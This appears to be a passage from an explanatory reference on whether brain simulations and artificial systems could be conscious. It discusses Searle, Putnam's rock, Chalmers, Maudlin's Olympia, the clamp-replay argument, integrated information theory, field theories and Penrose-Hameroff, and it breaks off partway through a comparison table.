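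Searle imagines a simulated brain made of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. A man who knows no Chinese follows English instructions about which valves to turn, and eventually an answer in Chinese comes out. Searle thinks it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese, even though they copy the brain's pattern of firing. Adding pipes for every chemical reaction wouldn't change his mind, because the system would still copy only the form of what the brain does.

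Searle allows that something other than a living human brain could have a mind. Martians, for example, might have minds based on a different chemistry. He calls this an empirical question, like whether something other than chlorophyll could support photosynthesis. He could therefore accept that an artificial brain made of the right materials has a mind while denying that a perfect simulation of a human brain does.

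Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, answers a related example in which the man shuffles written symbols instead of turning valves. As with the one person who does the work of all the neurons, he says that the marks on paper form a second system, and that the man need not share its understanding. Searle had already replied to this kind of answer that the man could memorize all the rules and symbols and still understand no Chinese. But a defender of the second system can say that it is now inside the man's head and still separate from his mind. The example shows that the man doesn't understand Chinese, which both sides accept, but they still disagree about whether the system does.

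### What a simulation keeps

Simulating some things produces real instances of them. Chandaria and colleagues give the example of a program that simulates a desktop calculator's logic gates. When someone enters 2 + 2, the program really adds the numbers, so the simulated calculator is a calculator. Digital money is also real money, but a digital tikka masala is not a real tikka masala.

They explain the difference with a conditional:

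- if a property depends on the algorithm, or on something coarser such as input-output behaviour, a simulation preserves it;
- if it depends on something finer, such as the physical material, the simulation discards what matters.

Some things, such as addition, can be done by silicon, gears or brains. Others depend on a particular material, as rain does, because it has to be made of water.

A brain can multiply 7 by 8, and it uses glucose to do so. A simulation of the brain would also get 56, but it would use no glucose. Consciousness could be like the multiplication or like the use of glucose, and the conditional doesn't establish which. Chandaria and colleagues conclude that Searle's argument assumes an answer to this question. A functionalist who offers the calculator as proof that a simulated mind is a real one also assumes an answer.

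Whether extra detail could make a simulation conscious depends on what consciousness is based on. If it depends on an algorithm that the brain carries out partly through slow chemical signals, a spiking simulation might miss that algorithm, while the molecular simulation would include it. If it depends on real molecules, even simulating every atom wouldn't help, because the simulation would still only represent the brain's chemistry.

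Kanai and Ma give another reason to question the storm comparison. Simulated water can't wet the computer, but inside the simulation it can dissolve virtual salt or make a virtual body float. They think we have to decide which causal relations matter before we can say whether a simulation has left something out. This fairly answers anyone who thinks simulated water fails simply because the computer stays dry. It doesn't show that anyone in the simulation feels wet, since the virtual body would have to belong to a conscious being.

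### A rock that runs a program

The conditional also assumes that the computer carries out the brain's algorithm. In his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that nearly any physical system can be counted as carrying out any algorithm. If he was right, and some computation is sufficient for consciousness, then nearly everything is conscious.

His argument uses finite-state automata, abstract machines with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Take one that alternates between A and B and receives no input. Over seven minutes it goes through ABABABA. Now take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Its exact physical state never repeats, because radiation from outside keeps changing it, so each minute has its own set of states, s₁ to s₇. Define

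a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇, and b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆.

The rock goes through the sequence abababa, matching the automaton step by step. The same method works for any automaton without input, so Putnam concluded that an ordinary rock implements all of them. Searle similarly claimed in 1990 that his wall was implementing the word processor WordStar.

Chalmers replies that the rock matches only one run of the automaton. A system implements an automaton only if it would also have followed the automaton's rules under other conditions. If something had jolted the rock at 12:03, it could have ended up in a state that belongs to neither a nor b. If the automaton also had a rule for going from C to D, nothing in the rock would correspond to that rule, because C never occurred in that run.

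He then shows that requiring these counterfactuals is not enough, because any system that contains a clock and a dial still implements every automaton that has no input. The clock goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, which makes the transitions reliable. The dial stays wherever someone sets it, so its settings provide spare states to stand for the automaton's states that didn't come up.

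Automata with input are harder to fake, but a system that records all its inputs can still do it. The parity machines from the beginning of this reference show how. The lookup table has a register that stores the bits it has received. Call the register's state "even" if it contains an even number of 1s, and "odd" otherwise. Whatever the register contains, a new 1 switches it from one group to the other and a new 0 leaves it where it was. This is exactly what the loop's single stored bit does. Until the table runs out of entries, it therefore implements the loop's automaton, counterfactuals included. (An emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense would need a one-to-one match between states, whereas this definition allows many physical states to stand for one abstract state.)

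Chalmers finds results like this troubling. If minds depended on automata of this kind, functionalism would be close to behaviourism, because two people who behaved alike would have the same mental states as long as each carried a dial and a video camera to record their inputs.

His solution, the combinatorial-state automaton, describes a system by many components and their dependencies, as his definition of functional organization does. To implement it, a physical system needs a separate region for each component, and the rules must hold for every combination of the components' states. These requirements make an enormous difference for a brain, but none for the parity loop, which has only one component. They also rule out describing a whole brain as one component with an astronomical number of states, which the phrase "fine enough grain" had left possible.

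Fake implementations are still possible in theory. Each component would have to record the previous states of all the others, so a system with three components would triple in size at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. With 86 billion components, one for each neuron, it would need more parts than there are atoms in the observable universe within eight steps. No rock can do this, but Chalmers admits that the possibility shows his definition still lacks something.

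The definition may also be too strict to include ordinary computers. Operating systems move stored values in memory and use pointers to track them, so a simulated molecule may have no fixed region of memory. Chalmers suggests two ways to allow for this but leaves the details open. He clearly wants such computers to count, but his stated definition doesn't guarantee that they do.

Another difficulty is that one machine can implement several complex automata at the same time. Chalmers accepts that a computer running two suitable programs would have two minds. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir thinks that simultaneous implementation undermines the idea that running the right computation is enough for a mind. He asks whether a different account of implementation could avoid this problem.

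### Whose states are they?

Kanai and Ma add a condition on where the computational states come from. They distinguish between simulating a brain, implementing a computation and intrinsically realizing it, and they think only the last matters for consciousness. A system simulates a brain if someone interprets its states as standing for the brain's. It implements a computation if its physical states follow the right rules across the whole range of inputs and disturbances. It intrinsically realizes the computation if, in addition, the differences between those states affect how the system itself behaves, and the states are not just an observer's groupings.

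In the earlier calcium example, a program stores the number of free calcium ions in a small volume, 20, as the binary number 10100. If an experimenter flips the bit worth 8, the number becomes 11100, or 28. The binding rate then rises from 1 to 1.4 per millisecond, while the release rate stays at 1 per millisecond, so the average wait until the next reaction falls from 0.5 to about 0.42 milliseconds.

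The machine therefore treats those bits as a number, and it responds to the change as a real volume of fluid would to eight more ions. A film of the computer's memory would contain the same bits in the same order, but altering one frame would not change the next. The rock fails too, because someone who disturbed it during the first minute would have no reason to expect the automaton's rules to predict what it does next.

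Searle would object that the number stands for calcium only because a programmer says so. Functionalists can agree, because they think consciousness depends on how the numbers affect one another, not on what they stand for. Those effects would stay the same if someone reinterpreted the program as a model of a market, with traders in place of ions.

The same test distinguishes the parity loop from the table, even though both implement the loop's automaton. The table has no single part that corresponds to the loop's flip-flop, so someone would have to keep correcting the register's contents to keep it in the "even" group.

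Their main result is a conditional too. If a property related to consciousness depends only on a system's intrinsic causal and computational organization, and a machine realizes the same organization as a brain, the machine has that property. They say openly that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. They also give a version for imperfect copies:

difference in experience < L × ε,

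where the difference between the two organizations is less than ε, and L says how strongly experience can change when organization does. Nobody knows how to measure either quantity for a brain, or whether such an L exists.

So the result doesn't show that the molecular simulation is conscious. Searle's supporters can still deny it by saying that consciousness depends on something other than organization, or by identifying a part of the organization that the computer lacks. Kanai and Ma leave open whether an ordinary digital computer could meet their condition. Supporters of integrated information theory argue that it couldn't, because of how its hardware is built.

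Kanai and Ma want critics to specify what the simulation is missing, rather than just calling it a simulation. This is reasonable, but people who think the simulation would be conscious also have a burden of proof, because nobody has shown that the brain's organization is enough for consciousness.

### Olympia

Chalmers distinguishes a system that really computes from a rock by asking what the system would have done under other conditions. Kanai and Ma also rely on counterfactuals when they ask how a system would respond to interventions. But it seems strange that the pain of a headache now could depend on things that never happen.

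Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, challenges this point. He argues that over a limited period every open system goes through the sequence of states that occurs in a particular run of an automaton. This is weaker than Putnam's claim that everything implements every automaton. If that sequence of states were enough for experience, rocks would have experiences. To avoid this conclusion, a computationalist has to say that the unused alternatives also contribute to experience.

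In 1989, the philosopher Tim Maudlin designed an imaginary machine, Olympia, to show how odd that is. A simplified version goes like this:

1. Start with a computer made of water troughs, where full and empty troughs stand for 1s and 0s. Suppose that it runs a program that is enough for consciousness, and record everything that happens on one particular input.
2. Build Olympia, a machine whose arm moves along a row of troughs, filling and emptying them in the recorded order. It repeats that run but can do nothing else.
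3. For each step, attach a copy of the original computer that will take over if a trough is not in the expected state. Olympia and the copies together can now respond correctly to every input.
4. Run the whole machine on the recorded input. Everything goes as expected, so the copies never move.
5. Jam the connections to the copies and run it again.

The water moves identically in steps 4 and 5, but only the machine in step 4 has the right counterfactuals. Someone who thinks that computation requires these counterfactuals and is enough for consciousness seems committed to saying that Olympia is conscious until someone jams the connections. According to Chalmers, Maudlin found it implausible that blocking a connection in a static part of a system could change its experience, and concluded that computation can't be the basis of the mind. Chalmers accepts that counterfactuals are part of computation,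 and says only that the argument needs a longer answer than he gives.

Eric Barnes replied in 1991 that a computation needs the right causal history. In the original computer, the contents of the troughs help cause what happens next, whereas Olympia's arm makes the same movements whatever the troughs contain. On this view, Olympia isn't performing the computation on this run even when the copies are attached, so jamming them doesn't change whether the computation occurs.

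Colin Klein argued in 2008 that computing consists of parts exercising their own dispositions. A valve that opens when a trough fills does so because of how it is built, whether or not there is spare machinery elsewhere. A system can therefore carry out a program on some inputs even if it would fail on others. This lets a computationalist appeal to dispositions without having to say that idle copies matter.

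Kanai and Ma's answer is similar to these. They count a component as part of the relevant organization only if it helps produce the system's current state. Olympia's copies don't, but in a looped circuit the machine reads and rewrites the stored bit at every step, so the part that supports the alternatives is also active during the actual run.

These replies work well for added machinery but less well for neurons that aren't firing. At any moment most neurons in a brain are silent, and removing one would often change nothing right away. If only parts that are doing something count, it isn't obvious that silent neurons count. One could answer that a neuron's silence matters because its neighbours would behave differently if it fired, but that again relies on what would have happened. The digital simulation is an easier case because the program looks up the numbers for a silent neuron and uses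 them to calculate what happens next.

### Replaying a brain

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, make a similar argument using the brain's own neurons, so objections about troughs or badly designed copies don't apply. They imagine a woman who sees a green light and presses a button when she becomes aware of it. Researchers record the voltage of every neuron in her brain from the moment the light comes on until she presses the button. Then they play the recording back into the same neurons.

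Nobody can do this to a person, so the researchers simulated a very small version, with five cortical neurons, a to e, and two input nodes. Each neuron receives signals from three of the others. A green light activates both input nodes, which makes all five neurons fire. A red light activates only one input node, and only neuron b fires. The circuit stands in for whatever computation a functionalist thinks is enough for consciousness, though the researchers don't claim that the circuit itself is conscious. The argument is meant to work the same way for a larger circuit.

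The replay can work in two ways. One overwrites each neuron's voltage, so the neurons no longer affect one another. The other uses a voltage clamp, a standard laboratory device that measures a neuron's voltage, compares it with a target and injects current only if the two differ. The table shows the results for the clamp when its target is the recording of the green light.

| Light | Clamp | Neurons that fire | What the clamp injects |
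|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Off | All five | Nothing |
| Red | Off | Only b | Nothing |
| None | On | All five | Current that replaces both missing inputs |
| Red | On | All five | Current that replaces the missing input |
| Green | On | All five | Nothing |

The last row matters most. The neurons' activity already matches the recording, so the clamp never intervenes, and they drive one another just as they did when it was off. But with the clamp on, the circuit would have done the same thing under a red light or in the dark, so it no longer distinguishes green from anything else. Gidon and colleagues call the device a counterfactual eraser because it removes the alternatives without changing the actual activity.

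If experience depends on the computation, and the computation depends on what the brain could have done instead, then switching on the clamp should change or end the experience of green, even though the brain's activity stays the same. The researchers take this as a reason to doubt that consciousness arises from computation.

They compare the clamp with a pair of glasses that turns all light green. Like the clamp, the glasses make the same neurons fire whatever is in front of the subject, but they change only the input. A functionalist would expect the subject to still experience green, because the brain could still have responded differently to a different signal.

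In a living brain, the clamp would rarely be completely idle. Neurons are noisy, so their activity would drift from the recording even with the same light, and Gidon and colleagues acknowledge that the clamp would have to remove the new noise and restore the recorded noise. The argument works better for the molecular simulation, because a computer's "random" numbers usually come from a procedure that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called a seed. A programmer could record a run, then add an instruction to compare every value with the recorded one and correct any that differ. With the same input and seed, the program would make billions of comparisons and never correct anything.

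### The price of each answer

A functionalist can accept that the clamp changes the experience. Saying that the clamp does nothing is a little misleading, because it constantly measures the neurons and would act if they strayed. Turning it on makes the system physically different, and a functionalist can say that consciousness depends on this difference as well as on the neurons' activity.

But suppose someone turns the clamp on and off while the green light is shining. The woman's neurons fire in the same way throughout, so she cannot notice, remember or report a change. If her experience comes and goes anyway, it does so without her knowing, which Chalmers finds incredible in the dancing qualia argument. This result is consistent with his principle, because the clamp alters her functional organization. But it weakens his argument for the principle, since a functionalist who accepts the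 result can no longer treat unnoticeable changes in experience as absurd.

Another answer is that the clamp isn't part of her brain. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, though it wouldn't break if someone dropped it. Similarly, one could say the neurons keep their dispositions and the clamp only prevents some of them from showing. This fits Klein's account and explains why overwriting the voltages would be worse, because the neurons would no longer be driving one another.

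Gidon and colleagues reply that a functionalist shouldn't care whether a device is inside or outside the brain, only whether it changes the functional organization, and the red light case shows that it does. The functionalist therefore needs a principled way to say where the system ends. Kanai and Ma's conditions seem to conflict on whether to include the clamp. The clamp injects no current on the actual run, which suggests leaving it out. But if an experimenter silences neuron a, the clamp immediately makes it fire again. The brain then no longer responds to interventions as it did, which suggests including the clamp.

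In a 1969 argument about moral responsibility, Harry Frankfurt imagined a device secretly implanted in Jones's brain that will force him to commit an immoral act if he tries to back out. Jones goes through with it by himself, so the device never acts. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise. If an idle device can't take away Jones's responsibility, perhaps it can't take away his consciousness either. The comparison is only suggestive, because responsibility and consciousness may depend on different things.

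A functionalist could also drop the counterfactual requirement and say that the actual sequence of states is enough for consciousness. Then neither the clamp nor Olympia's copies would make a difference. But this removes Chalmers's main reason for denying that the rock runs the program, and a recording of a brain would be as good a candidate for consciousness as the brain itself.

People who reject functionalism also face a problem. If neural activity is enough for consciousness, overwriting the voltages should preserve it, since every neuron still does what it did before. The neurons no longer need to be connected, or even in the same place. In a 2022 thought experiment, Gidon and colleagues concluded from this reasoning that scattered neurons could share an experience, which they considered absurd. To avoid that conclusion, one has to say that the neurons must cause one another to fire.

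Whether the clamp disturbs causation depends on what "cause" means. On one well-known account, a causes b to fire only if b wouldn't have fired without a. With the clamp on, b would have fired anyway, so the clamp disturbs causation as well as computation. Gidon and colleagues avoid this by using a mechanistic account, on which a causes b to fire if the signal actually travels from a to b. But a functionalist can use the same account to say that the computation continues, much as Barnes and Klein do. If so, the replay argument threatens only versions of functionalism that require counterfactuals to hold.

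Gidon and colleagues suggest that experience may depend on "natural" counterfactuals instead, such as how living tissue would respond to a change in temperature or acidity. They say nobody can erase these without altering the brain's structure or dynamics. This doesn't seem to help. While the clamp is on, warming a neuron wouldn't change its voltage either. If the neuron's natural dispositions survive because they belong to the tissue, its disposition to respond to other neurons should survive for the same reason.

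Supporters of integrated information theory have to accept that the idle clamp greatly reduces consciousness. Gidon and colleagues find this as counterintuitive as the functionalist's version, but they don't think it formally challenges the theory. The theory ties consciousness to what a system could do and allows even a brain with no active neurons to be conscious. However accurate the molecular simulation is, the theory's supporters can't judge whether it is conscious without examining the machine that runs it.

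## Does it matter how the machine running the simulation is built?

If both worked perfectly, an electronic copy and a molecular simulation of the same brain could give the same answers to the same questions for years. On some theories they might still differ completely in consciousness, because the copy has a physical part for every neuron, while the simulation has only numbers in memory. Integrated information theory is the most developed of these. Others identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field or with quantum events inside its cells. Kanai and Ma demand that their critics specify what the simulation is missing, and each of these theories does.

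### Cause-effect power

IIT starts from properties that its supporters think every experience undeniably has. Someone who sees a white wall and a bed has a single experience, not one of the left half and another of the right. The experience also has definite limits, since it includes the wall in front of the person but not the one behind. IIT's supporters then look for physical counterparts of these properties in a system's power to affect itself. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* presents this step as an inference to a good explanation rather than a proof. A functionalist can agree that experience is unified but think the unity comes from the algorithm.

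The assessment goes roughly like this:

1. Divide the system into units with a limited number of states. Set it to each possible overall state and find the probability of every next state.
2. Choose a set of units and hold everything outside it fixed.
3. Find the next state over which the set's present state has the most power, and do the same for its previous state.
4. Cut the connections between parts of the set in every possible way, and find the cut that makes the least difference. The power lost at that cut is the set's integrated information, written φ.
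5. Compare all overlapping sets, and all ways of grouping units and moments into larger ones. Only the set with the highest φ counts.
6. In that set, find every group of units that has an irreducible cause and effect of its own, and how these causes and effects overlap. According to IIT, this structure is the experience. Adding up the φ values of its elements gives Φ, the amount of consciousness.

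The two chips that swap values at every step provide a small example. If A holds 1 and B holds 0, their next state is certain to be 0 and 1. If someone set the chips at random, the chance of that next state would be 1/4. The power of the present state over the next one is

p × log₂(p / chance) = 1 × log₂(1 / 0.25) = 2 ibits,

where p is the probability of the next state given the present one. An ibit, or intrinsic bit, is IIT's unit for this power.

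Now cut the connection from A to B, so that B's next value is random. The probability of the same next state falls to 1/2, and the loss is log₂(1/0.5), or 1 ibit. Cutting the connection from B to A has the same effect, and cutting both loses 2 ibits. Every cut loses something, so φ is above zero. (The full procedure also calculates the loss for causes, takes the smaller result, and adjusts for how many connections a cut affects.)

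Suppose instead that B copies A, but A gets its value from outside. B then has no influence on A, so a cut that blocks influence from B to A changes nothing. The least damaging cut determines φ, so φ is zero. Any system in which influence passes in only one direction also scores zero, however large it is. In the parity example, the chain of XOR gates scores zero, while the loop scores slightly above zero because its stored bit affects its own next value.

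Networks of the same size can have very different values of Φ. Chandaria and colleagues compare two of the theory's six-unit networks. One, whose connections run mostly one way, has a Φ of 0.48 ibits, while the other, a varied lattice with many feedback connections, has a Φ of 11,452 ibits. The second total is so large because groups of units in the lattice have many overlapping causes and effects.

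### Only the highest value counts

Step 5 applies IIT's exclusion postulate. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives an example with three units, a, B and C. Unit a alone has a φ of 0.06, the pair aB has 0.17, and all three together have 0.13. The pair has the highest value, so under IIT it is a complex, a system that exists as one thing for itself. Neither unit a alone nor the trio has an experience of its own, according to the theory.

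Without the exclusion rule, one head would contain a huge number of minds, because leaving out any one neuron gives a slightly different system that is still highly integrated. The rule allows only one of these overlapping systems to be conscious.

The rule also applies to grain, in both space and time. IIT's supporters expect the highest value in a human brain to occur over certain parts of the cortex, but only measurement could establish the units and time steps. The same procedure applies to a computer, and its hardware might have its highest value at a completely different scale from the brain it simulates.

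### Four gates and 117 gates

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, tested this on two systems small enough to analyse. One was a network of four two-state units, P, Q, R and S, with feedback between them, and the other was a basic stored-program computer with 117 units, which they programmed to simulate the network exactly.

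| | Network | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| φ of the whole | Above zero | Zero |
| Φ | 391.25 ibits | Under 6 ibits |
| Effect of changing the program | Not applicable | None on its cause-effect structures |

*Only what exists can cause* (2022) explains that the computer as a whole is fully reducible, but that parts of it, such as the memory registers and the clock, have small φ values of their own. These parts would have the same cause-effect structures whatever system the computer was simulating. On this theory, simulating a brain would therefore not make the computer conscious.

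A machine full of feedback can still score zero as a whole, partly because of its clock. In a typical computer, the clock sends pulses to the other parts, and none of them act back on it. Any set of parts that includes the clock and something it drives can therefore be cut without loss. Adding one wire back to the clock would raise the score only slightly, because the machine could be cut at that wire with little loss.

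*Consciousness* (2014) similarly predicts that a computer simulating a human brain would probably break up into many tiny complexes, because each element in a digital circuit connects directly to only a few others. Each complex would last no longer than one tick of the computer's clock. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) puts the highest value at the level of single gates.

Findlay and colleagues conclude that two systems can be functionally equivalent without having the same experience, whatever function they perform. But Chandaria and colleagues count the network and the computer as equivalent in behaviour and not in algorithm, so a computational functionalist might also expect them to differ in experience. The example is useful because it shows exactly how IIT distinguishes a system from its simulation, but it isn't independent evidence for the theory, since someone can accept every number in the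 table and still doubt that Φ measures consciousness.

Extending the result to a real computer also requires an argument. A set of 117 units has about 1.7 × 10³⁵ subsets, and a modern processor has billions of transistors. One can rule out any subset with a one-way break in it, but nobody has calculated Φ for a whole processor. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Chalmers has asked IIT's supporters to explain why, on their theory, machines of the usual design can't be conscious.

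IIT doesn't require living matter. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as a person. The electronic copy seems most likely to qualify, but that depends heavily on the design of each artificial neuron. An analogue circuit that reproduces the cell's currents could plausibly serve as one unit. If each neuron were a small digital processor, the gates inside it would also be candidate units, and integrated information might again be highest at the level of the gates.

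A theory that bases consciousness only on hardware can also imply that unexpected systems are conscious. In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that simple networks of logic gates could have more integrated information than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Giulio Tononi, who devised IIT, accepted that a large enough grid of simple units would be conscious. Critics consider this a reason to reject the theory, while supporters consider it a surprising discovery.

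### Unfolding a brain

An engineer could in principle replace a brain's feedback with extra parts, as the chain of XOR gates does for the parity loop. Suppose an electronic network has 86 billion simple units and updates every millisecond. To replace it for one second, the engineer would build 1,000 copies of every unit and arrange them in layers, each connected only to the next. Each layer would receive the sensory input for its millisecond and compute what the original network would have done in that millisecond.

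Unfolding one second of the network's activity takes 8.6 × 10¹³ units, which is still tiny compared with a lookup table for the same second. The unfolded network has a φ of zero, but it produces the same words and movements as the original until its layers run out.

In *The unfolding argument* (2019), Doerig, Schurger and colleagues use such cases against IIT and every other theory that ties consciousness to feedback in the physical structure:

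1. Scientists test theories of consciousness by comparing their predictions with what people report or do.
2. For any network with feedback, there is one without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. The two networks therefore give the same reports in every experiment.
4. IIT implies that one may be conscious and that the other isn't.
5. So IIT is either false or beyond the reach of experiment.

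One could object that the argument considers only inputs and outputs. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) raises a related problem using one-way systems that are isomorphic to integrated ones, so the two kinds of system match in more than outward behaviour.

Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun answered Doerig and colleagues in 2019 by calling for a move "beyond functionalism/behaviorism". IIT's supporters start from experience and treat reports as a fallible sign of it. They can test the theory on humans, whose brains are alike and whose reports are usually trustworthy. For example, the theory should explain why consciousness fades in dreamless sleep although the brain remains active. They think that if the theory passes enough of these tests, we should trust it about machines too, even when it contradicts a machine's reports.

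This is a reasonable way to defend the theory as science, since every theory has to extend its findings from humans to other systems. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) finds a similar difficulty for any theory whose predictions can vary while the reports stay the same. But tests on humans can't easily separate Φ from the brain's algorithm, because the two change together in a living brain. If Φ dropped during sleep, so would the processing that functionalists think matters for consciousness. Successful sleep experiments would therefore support IIT's claims about people much more than its claims about the unfolded brain.

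### More than one grain

Kanai and Ma share IIT's focus on a system's own structure, but they question two assumptions behind the verdict on computers.

One assumption is that a computer's units are its hardware elements. A unit could instead be a combination of several elements, which Kanai and Ma think might better describe the machine's own organization. If so, treating the computer as a collection of gates is an outside observer's choice.

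The other is exclusion. If consciousness can exist at more than one grain, small complexes in the hardware need not prevent a larger one from being conscious. A simulation that has the right organization at the level of its virtual neurons could then have an experience at that level, whatever its gates are doing. Kanai and Ma claim only that the conclusion about simulations depends on exclusion, not that exclusion is false.

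*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is also critical of IIT's claim that even a flawless simulation of a brain would lack consciousness.

Dropping exclusion brings back the problem of many overlapping minds in one head, and it doesn't establish that the simulation is conscious. At the grain of gates, the whole 117-unit computer scores zero, so anyone who thinks the simulation is conscious has to find a coarser grain at which the computer acts on itself as a whole. Kanai and Ma admit they have no rule for choosing the right grain. IIT has such a rule, but the case for it depends on accepting IIT's account of what makes an experience definite.

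### Electromagnetic fields

Ions flowing into and out of a neuron produce an electric field around it. When many neurons are active together, their fields add up, which is why electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity. Most neuroscientists treat the field as a by-product. Around 2000, Johnjoe McFadden and Susan Pockett independently proposed that consciousness is, or resides in, certain patterns in the field.

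McFadden thinks this explains how an experience can be unified. Neurons are separate and pass signals to one another, so they combine information only over time. A field extends through space, and he argues that it combines information from many neurons at once. In his theory the field also affects the neurons, so experience can influence what a person does.

The evidence for that influence is good, at least in brain tissue. Neurons can affect each other through electric fields without a synapse, which neuroscientists call ephaptic coupling. Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues (2011), in *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, applied weak fields to slices of rat cortex. The fields changed the voltage at the cell body by less than half a millivolt but still influenced when the cells fired, especially if the fields changed slowly. Fröhlich and McCormick (2010), in *Endogenous electric fields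 may guide neocortical network activity*, recorded activity in slices of ferret cortex and used it to control an applied field in real time. The tissue's slow rhythm strengthened when the applied field reinforced the tissue's own field and weakened when the applied field opposed it.

These results show that the field can affect firing, but not that it is conscious, since blood supply and temperature affect firing too. An older experiment suggests that the field's exact shape matters less than one might expect from the theory. In 1951, Karl Lashley and colleagues placed strips of gold foil on monkeys' visual cortex, and gold pins in it, to disturb the flow of current. The monkeys could still recognize patterns. Field theorists can answer that the metal may have altered only part of the field.

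It is also unclear whether a field unifies anything. The weak electric fields that different neurons produce in tissue add up at each point without interacting. The field has one set of values in the visual cortex and another in the auditory cortex, just as each area has its own neurons. Someone who doubts that separate neurons can form a single experience should have similar doubts about separate regions of a field.

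A simulation can calculate the field's influence. In a simple approximation, a small current I creates a voltage of

V = I / (4πσr)

at a distance r, where σ is how well the tissue conducts. With a current of 1 nanoampere and a typical conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre, the voltage 50 micrometres away is about 5 microvolts. A hundred neighbouring cells doing the same thing at once would produce about half a millivolt, if one ignores the current returning elsewhere. A compartment simulation could add these voltages to the outside of each cell membrane and use the result in its equation for firing.

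If the field matters only because it carries a signal, a calculation of this kind could replace it. But if the experience is the field, as McFadden and Pockett propose, the calculation would produce the right spikes but no experience. A computer has its own electromagnetic fields, but their shape depends on the layout of its circuits, and engineers try to keep them from affecting the processing. Evidence of ephaptic coupling can't show which view is right, because both predict that a brain will behave differently if its field changes.

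An engineer could also calculate the effect the missing field would have had on each chip in an electronic copy, and supply that effect to the chip. The copy would then keep the brain's functional organization without its field. Chalmers's fading argument applies to this case, and the field theorist would have to say that the person's experience disappears while their judgements about it stay the same. According to the field theory, the copy could be conscious only if its circuits also produced a sufficiently brain-like field.

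### Quantum events in microtubules

The physicist Roger Penrose argued from mathematics, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), that human understanding involves something no computer can calculate. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of mechanical rules for proving statements about arithmetic, if it is powerful enough, leaves some true statement unproved. According to Penrose, a mathematician who knows the rules are reliable can see that this statement is true, so the mathematician's mind can't be following those rules alone.

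The usual reply is that people might follow rules too complicated for them to check. If so, they couldn't know that the rules were reliable, and so couldn't see that the unproved statement was true. The rules might also be inconsistent, since mathematicians make mistakes. Few logicians accept Penrose's argument, but the rest of his theory could be true without it.

Penrose looked for the missing ingredient in quantum physics. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being in two places, until something makes it take on one of them. He proposed that gravity causes this collapse after a time of about

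τ = ħ / E,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E is an energy that grows with the difference between the two arrangements of mass. A collapse after 25 milliseconds would require an E of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules.

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, suggested that this might happen in microtubules, the tiny protein tubes that give cells their shape and carry materials around inside them. Penrose and Hameroff proposed that superpositions spread across microtubules in many neurons, that the cells influence how these superpositions develop, and that each organized collapse is a moment of experience. There might be about 40 such moments a second.

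The main objection is that a brain is warm and wet, so collisions with surrounding molecules quickly destroy a superposition, a process called decoherence. Max Tegmark calculated in *Importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000) that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The theory requires 25 milliseconds, which is 250 billion times longer. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled the wrong kind of superposition, but their own estimate of 10 to 100 microseconds was still too short. They suggested that ordered water and a surrounding gel might protect the microtubules for long enough, but that was a conjecture about conditions inside living neurons.

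Supporters also point to experiments with anaesthetics. Khan, Wiest and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, gave male rats either an inactive injection or epothilone B, a drug that stabilizes microtubules. The rats then breathed 4 per cent isoflurane, an anaesthetic gas, and the researchers timed how long each took to lose the reflex that turns it upright. Rats given epothilone B took 69 seconds longer on average. Repeated exposure to the gas didn't explain the delay.

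This suggests that microtubules play some part in the effects of isoflurane. But the test measured a reflex in a small group of animals, and the drug could have acted through the microtubules' ordinary functions, such as carrying materials to synapses. The experiment does not distinguish a quantum effect from a chemical one.

Kalra and colleagues (2023), in *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules*, studied microtubules outside the body. They used ultraviolet light to add energy to one of the building blocks of the tubes' proteins and found that the energy travelled 6.6 nanometres, farther than a standard theory predicted. The anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced the distance. The added energy lasts only billionths of a second, and the experiment involved no neurons, so it doesn't show that superpositions last for milliseconds in a brain.

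A simpler explanation for one of these drugs, etomidate, is that it works mainly through a receptor for the neurotransmitter GABA. In 2003, Jurd and colleagues reported that mice with a single changed amino acid in that receptor were much less sensitive to the drug. If etomidate caused unconsciousness mainly by disturbing microtubules, changing the receptor shouldn't have made so much difference.

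If Penrose is right that the relevant physics can't be computed, a perfect digital simulation of the brain is impossible, because the program would eventually get even the brain's behaviour wrong. Kanai and Ma accept that ordinary digital simulation may then fail, though another kind of physical device might work. A quantum theory could instead hold that the process is computable but has to happen physically for there to be consciousness. An ordinary computer could then simulate the process in principle, but might need enormous computing resources. Describing 300 two-state particles in full generality takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. On this kind of theory too, the simulation would lack the physical event needed for consciousness.

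### Clocks and serial processing

The table applies each theory to the nine systems, assuming that the simulations run on ordinary digital computers.

| System | IIT | Field theories | Penrose-Hameroff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living brain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Living tissue in culture | To some degree, if the cells act on one another | Possibly | Possibly |
| Brain with some electronic neurons | Yes, if the circuits keep the causal structure | Depends on the circuits' fields | Depends on the living cells that remain |
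| Electronic copy | Probably, with suitable circuits | Only with a brain-like field | Not without the right quantum collapses |
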